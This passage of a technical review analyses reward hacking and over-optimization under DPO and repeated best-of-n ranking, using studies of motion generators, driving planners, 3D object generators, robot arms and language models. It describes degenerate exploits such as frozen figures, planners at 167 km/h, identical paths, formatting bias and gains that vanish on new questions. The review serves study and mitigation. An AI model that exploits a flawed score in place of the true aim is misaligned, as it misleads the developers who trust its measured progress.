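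Without the anchor, ranking accomplished almost nothing. Control error was higher than in the starting model, and FID and jerk were about the same. Because jerk stayed high, the model had not collapsed into generating a motionless figure. This looks like drift rather than exploitation of a flawed score. The anchor alone helped moderately, and the best run used both ranking and the anchor.

### A driving planner that reached 167 km/h

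In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a much more severe failure in a diffusion planner that proposes the next eight seconds of driving. They first trained it directly by following the gradient of a reward with ten terms, including progress, staying on the route, comfort and avoiding collisions.

The result depended on the amount of training and the number of weights trained. In one experiment, training a small set of added weights for 500 steps reduced the planner's average sideways offset in new regions from 12.4 to 6.9 m. In another, after the researchers trained about three times as many weights for 2,000 steps on the test scenes themselves, the offset was about 24 m on all three maps, roughly five times its original value on two of them. They conclude that some solutions with large offsets score highly on the reward, and that a more flexible model reaches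 them sooner.

The plans became less comfortable after even moderate training. A separate program flagged any plan with jerk above 5 m/s³, sideways acceleration above 2 m/s², or speed changing faster than 3 m/s². On 500 test scenes, it flagged 0.8% of the starting planner's plans, compared with 80% to 88% for three reward-trained models. The reward included comfort, but its default weight was only 0.5, compared with 2 for progress and 4 for collisions. Training may have sacrificed comfort to improve the terms with more weight.

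To fix this, Li and colleagues trained on pairs instead. The better trajectory in each pair was a recorded human drive, and the worse one was a sample from a reward-trained model. They combined DPO with an anchor that penalizes the squared distance from the human trajectory:

$$\mathcal L=(1-w)\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+w\,\lVert\hat\tau-\tau_{\text{human}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the planned trajectory and $w$ is the anchor weight.

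| Training | Plans that broke a comfort limit |
|---|---|
| None (starting planner) | 0.8% |
| Direct reward | 80% to 88% |
| DPO, $w=0$ | 100% |
| DPO, $w=0.1$ | 53.3% |
| DPO, $w\ge 0.5$ | 0% to 13% |

Without the anchor, the median jerk was 3,627 m/s³, compared with 0.8 for the starting planner. The average planned speed was 46.6 m/s, or 167 km/h, though the test vehicle's top speed was 40 km/h. Every plan also broke a hard safety limit. The collapse occurred with every random seed the researchers tried.

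This outcome is the opposite of a frozen figure, and it again looks like drift.

The experiment is weak evidence about ranking a model's own samples, because neither trajectory in a pair came from the model in training. Outside samples also made SimPO drift in the language-model experiments. The choice of rejected samples mattered here as well. Comfort violations were 3.3% when the rejected drives came from one reward-trained model and 40% when they came from another.

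The best anchored configuration had no comfort violations on the 500 scenes, but results varied by up to 30 percentage points between random seeds. The comparison has no run with the anchor alone, so it doesn't show whether DPO contributed anything. In simulated cut-ins by other cars, the anchored planner collided 18.5% of the time, slightly more than the starting planner (17.0%) but far less than a reward-trained planner (39.8%).

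The researchers accepted a pair only if the human drive passed a test for careful, competent driving. Yet the best DPO planner failed this test in all 500 scenes, compared with 97.2% for the starting planner.

Li and colleagues blame the comfort problem on reward training, because the DPO planner changed the same kind of weights and did not have the problem. But the two recipes also differed in cost function, data and anchor. Another of their experiments points to a narrower cause. Undoing the training of only the layer that first processes the noisy trajectory reduced one reward-trained model's comfort violations from 81.4% to 7.4%, so most of this damage from direct minimization was avoidable without ranking.

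The study also includes a clear case of direct minimization producing a degenerate solution. A method called TENT adjusts a model during use, in this case by minimizing the spread among several plans for the same scene. The planner's offset fell to an apparently excellent 3.4 m, but the average distance between plans for different scenes also fell, from 105 m to 10 m, so the planner was proposing nearly the same path everywhere. The translation models that wrote the same hotel review for hundreds of sentences failed in a similar way.

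A vehicle can score well on comfort by barely moving. In one real-vehicle run, a reward-trained planner never exceeded 0.23 m/s and stopped permanently after 72 m. The scoring program found no comfort or safety violations in the recording, whereas a human driver on the same course had a comfort-violation rate of 37.7%. The same planner had completed the course earlier that day, so the stall doesn't prove that training had taught it to stop. The researchers added a check for progress.

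### Driving by safety rules and human example

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses human driving in the score as well as the loss. Its planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories, made by grouping recorded human drives, so it can choose a bad trajectory but can't generate one with enormous jerk.

A simulator gives each trajectory a safety score:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

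NC measures avoidance of at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether the car stays in the drivable area. EP is progress, TTC is the time left before a possible collision, and C is comfort. A car that makes no progress can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so standing still isn't the best solution here.

In the first stage of training, the planner learns to match a target distribution in which the probability of each trajectory is proportional to

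$$\text{Sim}^{0.1}\times\text{PDMS},$$

where Sim measures similarity to what the human driver did. The exponent makes this a gentle preference. A trajectory with a thousandth of the similarity still keeps half the target probability, if its safety score is the same. This stage uses the size of the score and involves no ranking.

The second stage is DPO. The planner samples 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the highest target probability is the preferred example. The rejected example is the trajectory closest to the human drive among those with a safety score below 0.3. These pairs train the planner to tell safe driving from unsafe driving that looks similar.

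| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity | 97.6 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Safety rules | 95.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

Training on the rules alone produced more aggressive driving, with more progress and more collisions. It also led to a lower overall score than training on both the rules and human examples, even though that score was all it optimized. The human examples therefore improved the planner's score on the rules, perhaps by helping it handle new scenes.

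DPO added 1.2 points. Pairing the best trajectory with the worst would have added only 0.5, so the choice of which trajectory to reject accounts for more than half of the gain. In the language-model experiments of Razin and colleagues, pairs of similar outputs did the most harm, but here they helped. One possible reason is that Shang and colleagues kept two anchors during DPO, a KL penalty and the loss from the first stage, but they report no run without these anchors.

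Of the five studies, this one comes closest to using the same cost in both ways, since both stages rely on the same safety score and human similarity. But the stages run one after the other and are not compared as alternatives. DPO also added 10 passes over the data after the first 30, and no run continued the first stage for 10 more passes instead. Shang and colleagues credit both the combined signal and the choice of rejected trajectories.

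On a second benchmark, where the car's actions affect what happens next, DriveDPO had the best driving score of the systems compared, at 62.02. Its comfort score was 26.79, well below the 46.01 of VAD, an older system. Comfort had been close to 100% for every system on the first benchmark, so improving it could barely raise the score there.

### Objects that stand without turning into blocks

Test-time optimization lets us examine direct minimization more closely. In *DSO*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted TRELLIS, a model that turns a picture into a 3D object, to produce objects that don't fall over. They generated 312,000 objects with it and let each one settle on flat ground in a simulator. They counted an object as stable if it ended up tilted by less than 20 degrees.

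They then trained the model on these labels in two ways. One was DPO on pairs of a stable and an unstable object made from the same picture. The other was direct reward optimization (DRO), which needs no pairs. Up to a weight that depends on the noise level, DRO minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[(2o-1)\,e\big],$$

where $o$ is 1 for a stable object and 0 for an unstable one, and $e$ is the model's error in removing noise from that object. For stable objects, this is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on good samples, so DRO has a kind of anchor built in. For unstable objects, it pushes the error up without limit.

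A model could make every object stable by producing cubes, as the researchers point out. To check for this, they compared each object with the true shape. Chamfer distance measures how far apart the two surfaces are, and the F-score measures how much of them matches within a small tolerance. The table compares DSO with two methods that optimize physics losses directly for each object.

| Test objects | Method | Runs that gave an object | Stable, of those | Chamfer distance, lower is better | F-score, higher is better |
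|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | TRELLIS | 100% | 85.1% | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
| All 65 | Atlas3D | 95.4% | 69.4% | – | – |
| All 65 | DSO with DPO | 100% | 95.1% | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| All 65 | DSO with DRO | 100% | 99.0% | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| 11 difficult | TRELLIS | 100% | 54.5% | 0.0529 | 72.48 |
| 11 difficult | PhysComp | 46.2% | 80.3% | 0.0698 | 53.73 |
| 11 difficult | DSO with DPO | 100% | 82.6% | 0.0509 | 73.07 |
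| 11 difficult | DSO with DRO | 100% | 95.5% | 0.0520 | 73.61 |

PhysComp edits a finished object until its center of mass lies above the area where it touches the ground. This made objects more stable but distorted them, lowering the F-score by almost 19 points. DSO with DPO reached about the same stability without the distortion. Defenders of ranking would predict both results.

However, PhysComp minimizes a continuous loss based on the center of mass, while DSO uses a yes-or-no label from a simulator. PhysComp also changes the object without passing it back through the generator, which makes implausible results more likely for the same reason that direct edits to a motion do. Atlas3D is even less comparable, because it builds its object from a text caption rather than the picture. Many of PhysComp's failures to produce an object came from numerical problems or a 30-minute time limit rather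 than hacking.

Ranking was safer in this task than it would be with jerk for two reasons. First, the label doesn't improve when an already stable object becomes more stable, so a cube ranks no higher than a horse that stands. Second, stability was unrelated to accuracy among the model's own samples. In 800 objects, the researchers found no significant correlation between tilt and Chamfer distance, so choosing stable samples did not mean choosing worse shapes, whereas choosing the sample with the least jerk nearly always means choosing a slower one.

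Ordinary fine-tuning on only the stable objects raised stability to just 89.5% and produced shapes as accurate as DRO's. Li and colleagues attribute the rest of DSO's gain to also learning from unstable objects.

DSO's DPO run had no anchor term, only the starting model inside the loss, and it held up for 8,000 steps. With much longer training, stability kept improving but the shapes deteriorated, and eventually the model began to "cheat" by adding a flat base under its objects. DSO generated all its training objects beforehand, so new samples can't have introduced the base. Either some stable objects already had one, or the network extrapolated from objects with wide feet. Training on 1/64 of the data also caused a collapse, but training on 1/16 gave results close to those from the full set.

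### Robot arms without an anchor term

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, also trained without an anchor term, and they repeated the ranking over several rounds. They used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. A vision-language model divides each attempt at a task into stages, such as grasping an object and moving it. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage. The score of an attempt $\zeta$ is

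$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta)+\lambda_2\prod_i e^{-C_i}+\lambda_3\,I_{\text{success}},$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$ and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the arm completed the task. The first term is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to the attempt. It favors attempts that are already typical of the model, so it works as a mild anchor inside the score.

The method pairs several of the best attempts at each task with several of the worst, applies DPO to whole attempts, and samples again. Success rates in simulation rose by 9 to 21 percentage points over the rounds, depending on the kind of task, though later rounds gained less. The researchers also removed parts of the score to see which mattered.

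| How the pairs were chosen | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full score | 43.1% |
| Without the model's own probability | 38.6% |
| Without the stage costs | 36.8% |
| A random success against a random failure | 34.6% |
| Without the success flag | 34.4% |

Removing the success flag hurt performance most. The flag measures the true aim almost directly, which a jerk cost can't do, so GRAPE may be stable without an anchor term more because of its score than because of ranking. The costs also helped, since choosing pairs by success alone was nearly as bad as ignoring success.

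Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with PPO would need too many new attempts and a reward that is hard to define, but they didn't test it. They compared GRAPE with fine-tuning on demonstrations and with DPO applied to single steps. In 300 trials on a real robot, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, step-by-step DPO 39.3% and fine-tuning 32.3%. The researchers attribute GRAPE's advantage to ranking whole attempts and learning from failures. None of the methods tested minimized GRAPE's costs directly, so this study doesn't compare ranking with direct minimization of the same costs either.

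They also changed the costs to emphasize either safety or speed. A collision cost has the same flaw as a jerk cost, because an arm can minimize it by never moving. The version trained for safety did not exploit this flaw. On the real robot, its collision rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8%, while its success rate rose from 34.6% to 54.3%. The version trained for speed took 126 steps per task instead of 142, but its collision rate rose to 58.5%. In simulation, however, it collided less often than the starting model.

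## What happens when ranking is repeated or the samples already contain the flaw?

Best-of-16 can't make any output more than 16 times as likely. That limit protects a developer who ranks once, using a model that rarely shows the flaw. But developers often fine-tune on the top-ranked samples, sample from the updated model and rank again, and many models already have flaws before the first ranking.

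### Five rounds do the work of a million samples

Suppose that in each round the model learns to copy the winners of best-of-16 perfectly. For a given output, let $F$ again be the probability that a sample from the starting model scores no better. After one round that probability is $F^{16}$. The next round raises it to the 16th power again, so after $k$ rounds it is

$$F^{16^k}.$$

After $k$ rounds of choosing the best of 16 samples and training on the winners, the model produces what best-of-$16^k$ would have picked from the starting model. Five rounds therefore match best-of-1,048,576 with only 80 samples per prompt. The need to draw so many samples helped keep best-of-n safe, and training on the winners removes it because each round starts from a model that already reflects the earlier selection.

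The table shows what happens to three flaws over these rounds. In the first two columns of results, a flawed output outranks every ordinary one. In the last column, the flaw only raises an output's score by one standard deviation of the ordinary outputs' scores, which are normally distributed.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Top-scoring flaw, 1 in a million at first | Top-scoring flaw, 5% at first | Flaw with a bonus, 5% at first |
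|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016% | 56% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.026% | over 99.99% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.41% | over 99.99% | 61% |
| 4 | 6.3% | over 99.99% | 76% |
| 5 | 65% | over 99.99% | 86% |

Real training sets are too small for a rare flaw to grow this smoothly. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, the first round has an 85% chance of containing no frozen figure. A model that could only memorize its 10,000 winners would then never produce a frozen figure again. Otherwise, the winners would most likely include exactly one, and the model would produce a frozen figure once in 10,000 outputs, 100 times as often as before.

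Repetition can be more dangerous than the calculation suggests, because neural networks also learn general tendencies from the examples they are trained on. In the earlier model, walks have an average speed of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With perfect copying, five rounds lower the average to 0.51, because the winners vary less each round and leave less to select from. If the network instead learns the winners' average speed but keeps its original spread, each round lowers the average by about 0.18, and it reaches 0.12 after five. The starting model would produce a walk that slow less than once in $10^{18}$ samples, so the factor of a million no longer limits how far the model moves.

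### A flaw that is already common

If one sample in twenty already has a top-scoring flaw, a single round of picking the best of 16 samples raises the share of flawed outputs to 56%, because the chance that all 16 are free of the flaw is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. After a second round, only about two outputs in a million are free of it.

Formatting habits are common in models' samples. A list or a bold phrase becomes a fault if a model adds it only because the score rewards it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favor such formatting. They removed every answer with bold type or lists from the training comparisons, then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in format and labeled the formatted one as better. They tested the trained reward models on 200 pairs that also differed only in format.

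| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An unbiased model would be at 50%. The largest addition in the table was at most about 500 pairs, in a dataset of up to 71,600.

Zhang and colleagues then used reward models like these to rank a language model's own answers. For each prompt, they sampled five answers, paired the best with the worst, and trained with DPO. After one round, a chat model that already tended to use both formats used them more often. This happened even with the reward model trained on no biased pairs, which had almost no preference for lists on the test pairs. Lists may occur more often in answers that score well for other reasons.

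The experiment on repetition used a different model, with milder habits, and a reward model biased toward both formats. One run used all 60,000 prompts in a single round. Another used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, and after each round the updated model became the new reference and the source of new answers. After one round, the model in the second run used the formats about as often as the model trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. After three rounds, it used them much more often. Both runs scored the same number of answers, so the extra bias came from repeating the sampling and ranking with the updated model.

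PPO also ended with more bias than the single round of DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n exploits the same biases without any training. They explain that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content, so a method that looks for higher scores finds them first by changing the format.

### Gains that disappear on other questions

A ranking can also mislead without any visible exploit. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers to a question, and a fixed verifier model scored them without seeing the correct answer. Lin then used DPO to train the model on its best and worst answers. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions, this raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on other questions.

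Lin then applied the recipe to MMMU, which covers 30 subjects, using three models and two verifiers. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the six model-verifier combinations, in percentage points.

| How the pairs were chosen | Training questions | 200 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's ranking | +3.52 | −1.42 |
| Verifier's ranking, confident winners only | +5.87 | +0.98 |
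| Ranking by the correct answers | +6.67 | +0.80 |

A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen a success. Lin calls this silent negative transfer.

The drop is small, about three answers on 200 questions, and one of the six combinations accounts for more than half of it. It is clearer that the gain disappeared, and the last row shows that the verifier was only partly responsible. Even a perfect ranking added less than a point on new questions, so most of what the models learned applied only to the questions they had trained on.

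Lin separates the two causes by comparing directions of training. Let $a$ be the angle between the update that the verifier's ranking produces and the update that a correct ranking would produce. Let $b$ be the angle between the correct update for the training questions and the correct update for the held-out ones. If

$$a+b<90^\circ,$$

a small step along the verifier's update is sure to help on the held-out questions. On MathVista the angles were about 41° and 39°. For one combination on MMMU, $b$ alone was 72°, which left only 18° for the verifier's errors, and the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the helpful direction.

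Ranking four answers always produces a winner, even when all four are wrong. In one combination on MMMU, the winner was correct only 52% of the time. DPO gives ranking mistakes more weight as training goes on. At the start, the gradient from a pair in the wrong order exactly cancels the gradient from the same pair in the right order. Once the model has learned the right order, with a gap of $\Delta$ in log odds, the gradient from the wrong order is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as large as the gradient from the right one.

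The second row of the table shows Lin's remedy, which keeps a pair only if the verifier scored the winner at least 0.9. Raising the required score increased the share of correct winners from 52% to as much as 87%, while filtering by the gap between best and worst lowered it to 47%. A score's absolute level can therefore contain information that the order discards, and using it made ranking safer here.

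### When repeated training settles, oscillates or collapses

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze repeated preference training as a formula applied again and again. They use the IPO loss, which has an exact solution, and find similar behavior for DPO. If $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability of output $i$ after $t$ rounds, then

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(i)=\alpha\log\pi_t(i)+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)+\eta\,w_t(i)+\text{constant},$$

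where $w_t(i)$ is the probability that $i$ beats an output sampled in that round. The number $\alpha$ measures how closely the reference follows training. At $\alpha=0$ the starting model remains the reference, and at $\alpha=1$ the latest model replaces it every round. The strength of each update is $\eta$, the inverse of the $\beta$ in earlier formulas. A share $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source.

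Training settles on a single distribution, whatever its starting point, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert_2<1.$$

Here $P$ is the table of probabilities that one output beats another, and the norm measures how far those probabilities are from 1/2. Small updates, a reference close to the starting model, and some samples from a fixed source all help.

Oscillation needs preferences that go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each of three outputs beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, training circles forever when

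$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

Ranking samples by majority vote among three costs can produce circular preferences, because A may beat B on two of the costs, B may beat C on two, and C may beat A on two. Ranking by a single number can't produce such a cycle, and neither can PhysMoDPO's rule that a winner must be better on every score.

Collapse occurs when the order is consistent, as it is for jerk. Suppose that all ordinary walks tie and a frozen figure beats every walk. The frozen figure's win rate is then exactly one half higher than a walk's, however common frozen figures have become, so each round adds $\eta/2$ to the log odds of freezing. With $\beta=0.3$, that is 1.67 per round, and a one-in-a-million flaw starts with log odds of −13.8.

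| How closely the reference follows training ($\alpha$) | Frozen outputs after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model stays the reference) | 5 in a million |
| 0.5 | 28 in a million |
| 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 1 (latest model becomes the reference) | 100% |

With $\alpha=1$, frozen figures outnumber walks in the ninth round. If the reference stays fixed, rounds after the first change nothing, because the pull back to the starting model exactly balances the push toward freezing. DPO with labels from a program has no such balance, so the length of each round has to limit how far the model moves toward freezing.

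Chen and colleagues ran their formula on about 5,000 sets of preferences, each built from human ratings of four answers. In 118 of the sets, the preferences went in a circle. Larger values of $\alpha$ or $\eta\lambda$ made these circular sets oscillate more and the consistent sets concentrate almost entirely on one answer. They didn't train a language model, so the experiment confirms the formula's behavior but doesn't show how closely real training follows it.

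A more encouraging theorem comes from Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They consider a model whose answer is a number with some random spread, and a reward that is highest at the correct number. With the latest model as the reference in each round, the model's average error after $t$ rounds is its original error multiplied by

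$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the original spread. The variance of the answers shrinks by the same factor, so the model converges on the correct answer and stops varying. This is also a collapse, but a harmless one because the reward is the true aim. If the reward were highest at stillness, the same formula would describe a model that converges on stillness.

### Studies in which repetition did little harm

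Kim and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for two rounds. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers from the model, used a reward model to pick the best, and made that answer the preferred one in a DPO pair. The second round repeated this with the updated model. In 58.6% of comparisons on new prompts, the best of eight answers from the final model outscored the best of eight from a model trained with ordinary DPO. They also ran four standard benchmarks to check for reward hacking.

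| Model | MMLU, general knowledge | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | GSM8K, school mathematics | IFEval, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| After round 1 | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| After round 2 | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that there is "no consistent evidence of reward hacking". Nothing collapsed, and TruthfulQA recovered somewhat in the second round, but the final model scores below ordinary DPO on all four benchmarks, with a large drop in instruction following. Longer training could have caused these losses without any exploit. The researchers trained another model for two rounds on unchanged pairs, which could have settled this, but they report only its win rates. Two rounds are also too few to test for a flaw that takes four or five to appear.

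Reinforcement learning offers better evidence that repetition can reduce over-optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human judgment. In each round they collected new comparisons of the current model's answers and retrained a smaller reward model. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth regardless of the design choices they made.

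The scoring in that experiment improved between rounds because the new comparisons covered whatever the model had just learned to exploit. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. When a developer repeats a ranking with a fixed program, the exploitation compounds because the program isn't corrected between rounds. PhysMoDPO held up for three rounds with fixed scores, but it used several of them and an anchor.

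### A cautious first stage

Developers sometimes rank once with a strong pull toward the starting model and then switch to reinforcement learning on new samples. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution in the first stage hurts in the second, though one would expect it to help. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value is more cautious. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics.

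They measure hacking as the growth of the score relative to its starting value, minus the same quantity for accuracy. They add up this gap over the run wherever it is positive.

| $\beta$ in the DPO stage | Total hacking measure |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

Their explanation is that cautious training narrows the range of answers, and later training then finds the reward models' errors in that range faster.

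The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that the score grew less than accuracy did. In the least cautious run it fell to about −3 million, which suggests that the starting score was close to zero and that dividing by it made the measure unstable. The data also give little support for the proposed cause, since the entropy of the three models' outputs was almost identical, at 0.81 to 0.82. According to a proof in the appendix, a higher $\beta$ gives more entropy, not less.

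The same $\beta$ also set the penalty strength in the second stage, so Sahoo and colleagues didn't vary the first stage alone. Their result justifies checking whether a cautious first stage helps, but not avoiding one.

### Costs that must agree

A second cost can remove a flaw from the top of the ranking, which would help in both the one-in-a-million case and the 5% case, but how the costs are combined matters a great deal. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. It used GRPO rather than ranking, but each reward was either 0 or 1 and GRPO rescales rewards within a group. Requiring both therefore gave the model little more information than the order of its answers, so the findings should carry over to ranking. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter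 model.

| What earns a reward | Solved within four tries | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being correct | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Half for correct, half for short | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Only correct and short together | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Half for correct, full for correct and short | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short failed as badly as adding the two rewards. A nine-token guess is right about a fifth of the time, and long correct solutions earned nothing, so guessing was the easiest way to get a reward. The last rule rewards correct answers even if they are long, and gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. It lowered accuracy by about five points and shortened the answers by 44%.

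Giving correctness more weight did not reliably preserve accuracy. When the second reward was for a negative answer, a 90–10 weighting in favor of correctness preserved accuracy in the 4-billion-parameter model but destroyed it in a smaller one.

A developer could apply the last rule to motion by ranking every motion that does what the text describes above every motion that doesn't, and using jerk only to order the motions within each group. A frozen figure would then rank below any walk, even if frozen figures made up 5% of the samples. A slow walk would still rank above a normal one, because it has less jerk. The rule also requires knowing which cost or reward to trust. Li and colleagues trained briefly on each reward alone and trusted the one that changed the model least, which was correctness in every test they ran.

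### Changing the reference model

The results in the earlier table are a reason to keep the starting model as the reference, but a fixed reference also limits improvement, so developers replace it. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried a compromise, using a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far as the reference. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter language model and deliberately reversed some of the labels. The table below shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

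| Labels reversed | Latest model as reference, rounds 1, 2, 3 | Merged reference, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

Merging prevented the decline in the third round when 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong. The bottom row is closer to a flawed cost because most of its labels are wrong, and merging only slowed the damage in that case.

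The formula of Chen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much averaging the models could slow the spread of frozen figures. If averaging the models also averaged their log-probabilities, which is only roughly true, each round would add less than the last. With equal weights, frozen figures would outnumber walks after about 2,200 rounds instead of nine. Fu and Xue instead choose the weights that best separate winners from losers, with a term that keeps the weights from concentrating on one model. Under a flawed cost, the model that best separates winners from losers is likely to be the one that has exploited the flaw most. In their experiment, with 10% of labels reversed, learned weights did better than equal ones, 68.4% to 63.7%, but a developer who doubts the cost might prefer equal weights.

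For image generators, Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025), in *SEE-DPO*, found that repeated DPO distorted the images and that the usual tie to the reference was not enough to stop it. They blame a lack of variety in the starting model. Their remedy rewards varied output, which has the same effect as replacing the reference probability with

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\gamma)},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ gives a flatter reference. This reduced the distortions and made the images more varied. It could weaken the protection against rare flaws, however. At $\gamma=1$, an output that was a million times less likely than another under the reference becomes only a thousand times less likely.

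Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the starting model in every round was the most robust choice, while runs that continued from a later model often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Restarting is less useful when a developer fine-tunes on winners from the latest model, because those winners already reflect all the earlier selection and the restarted model learns the effects of that selection again. To avoid this, the developer also has to draw the samples from the starting model.

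### Fewer rounds and a held-out check

Using fewer rounds helps only against rare flaws. Each round can multiply a rare flaw's frequency by up to the number of samples, so two rounds of 16 samples allow the same 256-fold increase as four rounds of 4. A flaw in 5% of the samples wins most of the time in the first round of best-of-16, so even stopping after one round is too late.

A developer can decide when to stop by checking the model on prompts not used in training. In Fu and Xue's experiment with 10% of labels reversed, stopping the ordinary method after its second round would have kept a win rate of 61.5% instead of 59.7%. On prompts from another dataset, the difference was larger, 57.4% against 51.1%. The prompts have to be separate because accuracy can improve on the training questions alone. In Lin's results, it rose on those questions in five of the six combinations, while accuracy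 on other questions mostly fell.

The check also has to use a different measure from the ranking, one that doesn't share its flaw. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a common judge of language models, it preferred bold text in 89.5% of the pairs that differed only in format, and lists in about 76%. A developer who used it to check for excessive formatting would probably have recorded the extra formatting as an improvement.

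People can easily spot a frozen figure, and the limit on each round gives them time to notice it. If the model copies its winners faithfully, a one-in-a-million flaw affects 0.41% of outputs after three rounds and 6.3% after four. Someone who watches 500 motions after each round has an 87% chance of seeing a frozen one after the third, while the model is still usable. For the flaw that starts at 5%, the check has to come before any ranking. Watching 100 of the starting model's motions would reveal it more than 99% of the time.
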